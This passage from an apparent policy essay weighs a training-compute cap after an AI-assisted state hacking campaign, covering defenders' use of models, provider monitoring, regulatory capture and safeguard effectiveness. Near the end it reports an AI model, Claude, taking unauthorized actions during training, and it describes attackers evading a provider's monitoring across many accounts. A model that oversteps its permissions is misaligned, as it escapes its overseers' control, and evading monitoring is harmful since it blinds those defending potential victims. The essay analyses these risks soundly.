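| 10^24 FLOP from November 2025, existing models exempt | Unaffected | Possible with existing models | New large models prevented, but not better scaffolds or limited post-training |

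The table assumes that the cap applies to everyone and that states obey it. The entries on successors also depend on how well a treaty restricts research into better training methods. Scher calls this restriction one of the weak points in MIRI's plan because it is hard to verify.

### Do defenders need the stronger models?

Anthropic justifies further development by arguing that the same abilities are useful for defence. It wants Claude to help security staff detect and disrupt future versions of the attack.

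Google has some evidence that this can work. Royal Hansen told the House Committee on Homeland Security that Big Sleep, Google's AI system for finding unknown flaws, had found one that attackers already knew about and intended to use. Google reported it in time for a fix. Google has also built CodeMender, an agent that writes such fixes. Hansen also argued that an attacker needs to succeed only once while a defender has to be right every time, and that AI could reverse this by letting defenders find and repair flaws on a large scale.

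It is less clear whether defenders gain more than attackers. Organisations often take weeks to install a fix, and they remain exposed until they do. Discussing the Russian group's self-rebuilding malware in September 2026, Anthropic itself wrote that AI had "inverted the cost back onto defenders".

The defence argument is also much weaker against a cap that exempts existing models. Defenders would keep every model they had, including the ones Anthropic's investigators used on the GTG-1002 data, and would lose only the successors. The Center for AI Safety's *Cyberattacks & Datacenter Moratorium Bill* describes Project Glasswing, Anthropic's plan to use Mythos to protect infrastructure before such hacking ability becomes more widespread. The plan makes sense if attackers will soon have a similar model anyway. AISI estimates that open-weight models are only 4 to 7 months behind, so defenders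 would have to work quickly. Under a cap that everyone obeyed, attackers would not get the stronger model either, so defenders would have less need of it, though it would still help them find old flaws that attackers might discover by other means.

A limit on one country's models would be much worse for defenders. In June 2026, the US government blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos 5 models. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported warnings from dozens of security leaders that the government might be weakening American cyber defences. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, complained of "a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research". These warnings were predictions, and the restriction did not bind any foreign developer. The warnings are a good objection to unilateral limits, but they do not show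 whether defenders would be worse off under a cap that also bound their adversaries.

Such a cap might even favour Western governments. Uren argues that AI's speed and scale mainly benefit attackers who would rather hack many targets than stay hidden, and he expects Western agencies to keep to their slower methods. If he is right, China's hackers would lose more from a cap than Western agencies would.

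### Would attackers stay where someone can see them?

Logan Graham drew a different lesson from the campaign, telling the House Committee on Homeland Security that the attackers "had to use our systems" because American models were the best, and that this was why Anthropic could detect and stop them. He credited that lead to US controls on chip exports, which limit the computing power available to Chinese developers. If the United States relaxed the controls, he argued, China could train models as good at hacking as the American ones but without their safeguards, and "we simply won't see the attacks coming."

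The campaign supports the first part of this. Anthropic saw the operation because it ran on Anthropic's service, and the victims do not seem to have raised the alarm. But being able to see the operation did not let Anthropic prevent it, because the group worked for up to two weeks before Anthropic noticed. In 2026, other attackers used stolen keys that made them look like legitimate customers.

The advantage also might not have lasted long. In his written statement, Graham told the committee that many models then available "could soon" carry out such an attack. Representative Brecheen expected attackers to find other ways to get the technology if American companies blocked them. Open-weight models, which nobody monitors, have since come much closer to being able to carry out such an attack.

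It is also unclear how much of the American lead came from export controls. The policy was already changing when Graham spoke. At the same hearing, Representative Shri Thanedar criticised President Trump for agreeing to let Nvidia sell advanced AI chips to China. The gap in hacking ability between open and closed models has narrowed since 2025, but more chips, better methods and distillation could each have contributed. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in limiting its Chinese competitors.

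If Graham's reasoning is sound, it supports an international cap in one respect. Export controls work rather like a cap that applies only to China. A cap of 10^24 FLOP on everyone would have made it illegal to train DeepSeek V4-Pro. Attackers would have depended on monitored American models for longer, though they could still have used open-weight models that people had already downloaded. But a US-only cap would push attackers towards models that Anthropic cannot monitor.

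### A warning of worse to come

At least one organisation that wants to stop the development of superintelligence has cited the campaign. The Future of Life Institute's *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again* (2025) called it "likely just a preview of what's to come". The same newsletter reported that a statement demanding a prohibition on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support had more than 120,000 signatures. But the institute did not connect the two or use the campaign to argue for a limit on training compute. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning* also treated the campaign as a warning.

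The warning's forecast has been largely accurate. Within five months a model could finish AISI's simulated attack, and by September 2026 Anthropic was describing similar operations by criminals and a lone activist. But the forecast's accuracy supports a cap less than it may seem to, because many of those attackers may have used models that an exemption would have left in place.

MIRI had made its case for a halt before the campaign became public. In his talk, published on 26 August 2025, Scher said that if anyone had already trained a dangerous model, a treaty that lets people use existing models would have to "draw the line in a different place". GTG-1002 probably began its attacks within the next few weeks.

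MIRI's concern is superintelligence, so the campaign adds little new evidence for its cap. By Scher's reasoning, someone who does consider the model used by GTG-1002 dangerous should reconsider the exemption before lowering the limit on new models.

### The charge of regulatory capture

The campaign also started an argument about who benefits from regulation. According to the news site Common Dreams, Senator Chris Murphy wrote that AI would "destroy us" unless regulating it became a national priority "tomorrow". He did not propose a cap. Scott Wiener, a California state senator, used the news to defend state AI safety laws and accused the industry, except for Anthropic, of trying to get Congress to override them.

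As The Decoder reports it, Yann LeCun attacks Anthropic's motives in his reply to Murphy but identifies no particular error in its report. The article also mentions a similar accusation by David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser. Sacks made it on 14 October, a month before Anthropic published its report, so he was not reacting to the campaign (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). The accusation has persisted, and Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) describes the fear that Anthropic wants rules which only it can easily follow, at the expense of start-ups and open-source models.

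Anthropic's requests to Congress only partly fit this charge. At the December hearing, Graham asked for government testing of models, more sharing of threat information, and help for defenders. He also recommended "light-touch" transparency rules for the largest developers. None of this would shut out a small company with an open model. But the export controls he defended would hold back the Chinese companies that release many of the best open-weight models.

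A low cap would do little to benefit Anthropic, since the company could not train its next model. The exemption for existing models is more suspicious, because it would let Anthropic keep selling its models while nobody, including new companies, could legally train a new rival of the same size. Anthropic would still face competition from other existing models, including open-weight ones already in circulation. Critics of regulatory capture therefore have a better case against the exemption than against the cap itself. Miotti's treaty would avoid this problem by shutting down existing models above the limit.

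LeCun would reject either version. The CFA Institute (2026) quotes his rule as "Do not regulate research and development", and reports that he favours rules on deploying AI where it may affect people's rights. He opposes restrictions on closed models as well as open ones. TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) reports that he condemned the US restriction on Anthropic's models and compared it to banning the printing press.

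Rules on deployment could have covered the GTG-1002 campaign, because Anthropic controlled the service and could have been legally required to monitor it more closely. Such rules would do little to stop a spy agency from running an open-weight model on its own computers. To prevent that, governments would have to act before the developer publishes the model, which is the kind of restriction LeCun opposes.

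### No malicious hacking found on the strongest models

The best evidence for relying on safeguards instead of a cap comes from Anthropic's September 2026 report. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, and says that safeguards on Mythos greatly reduce its ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. If this is right, a developer can train a model well above the 2025 level and still keep attackers from using it.

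Zhipu's failed attempt to copy hacking skill from Fable also suggests that the safeguards had an effect, although Anthropic is the source for this too.

The finding is limited partly because the report covers December 2025 to August 2026, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview only in April 2026. Fewer attackers may also have had access to the strongest models, or attackers may have found Opus good enough. The lack of detected misuse could mean that safeguards stopped attackers or that attackers never tried.

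Anthropic could also have missed malicious operations on its strongest models. If there had been three, and it had a 50% chance of catching each one independently of the others, it would have had a one in eight chance of missing all three. The 50% is only an illustration, because the true detection rate is unknown. GTG-1002 showed that a careful group can spread an attack over many accounts to avoid notice.

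The statement covers misuse by customers but not harm that a model causes during the developer's own work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic slowed some training and testing after such incidents so that it had time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolated environments in which its models run. It also agreed to an independent review with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Safeguards against malicious customers may not control a model that breaks the rules by itself, and a cap on new training could prevent some of that risk.

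Anthropic's safeguards also apply only to its own service. Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety research group FAR.AI, said in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market". An attacker whom Mythos refuses can try Opus, another company's model or an open-weight one. For a skilled attacker, the best model with weak safeguards matters more than the best model overall. A binding cap would hold back new models of both kinds, but it would not add safeguards to the exempt models that attackers are already using.
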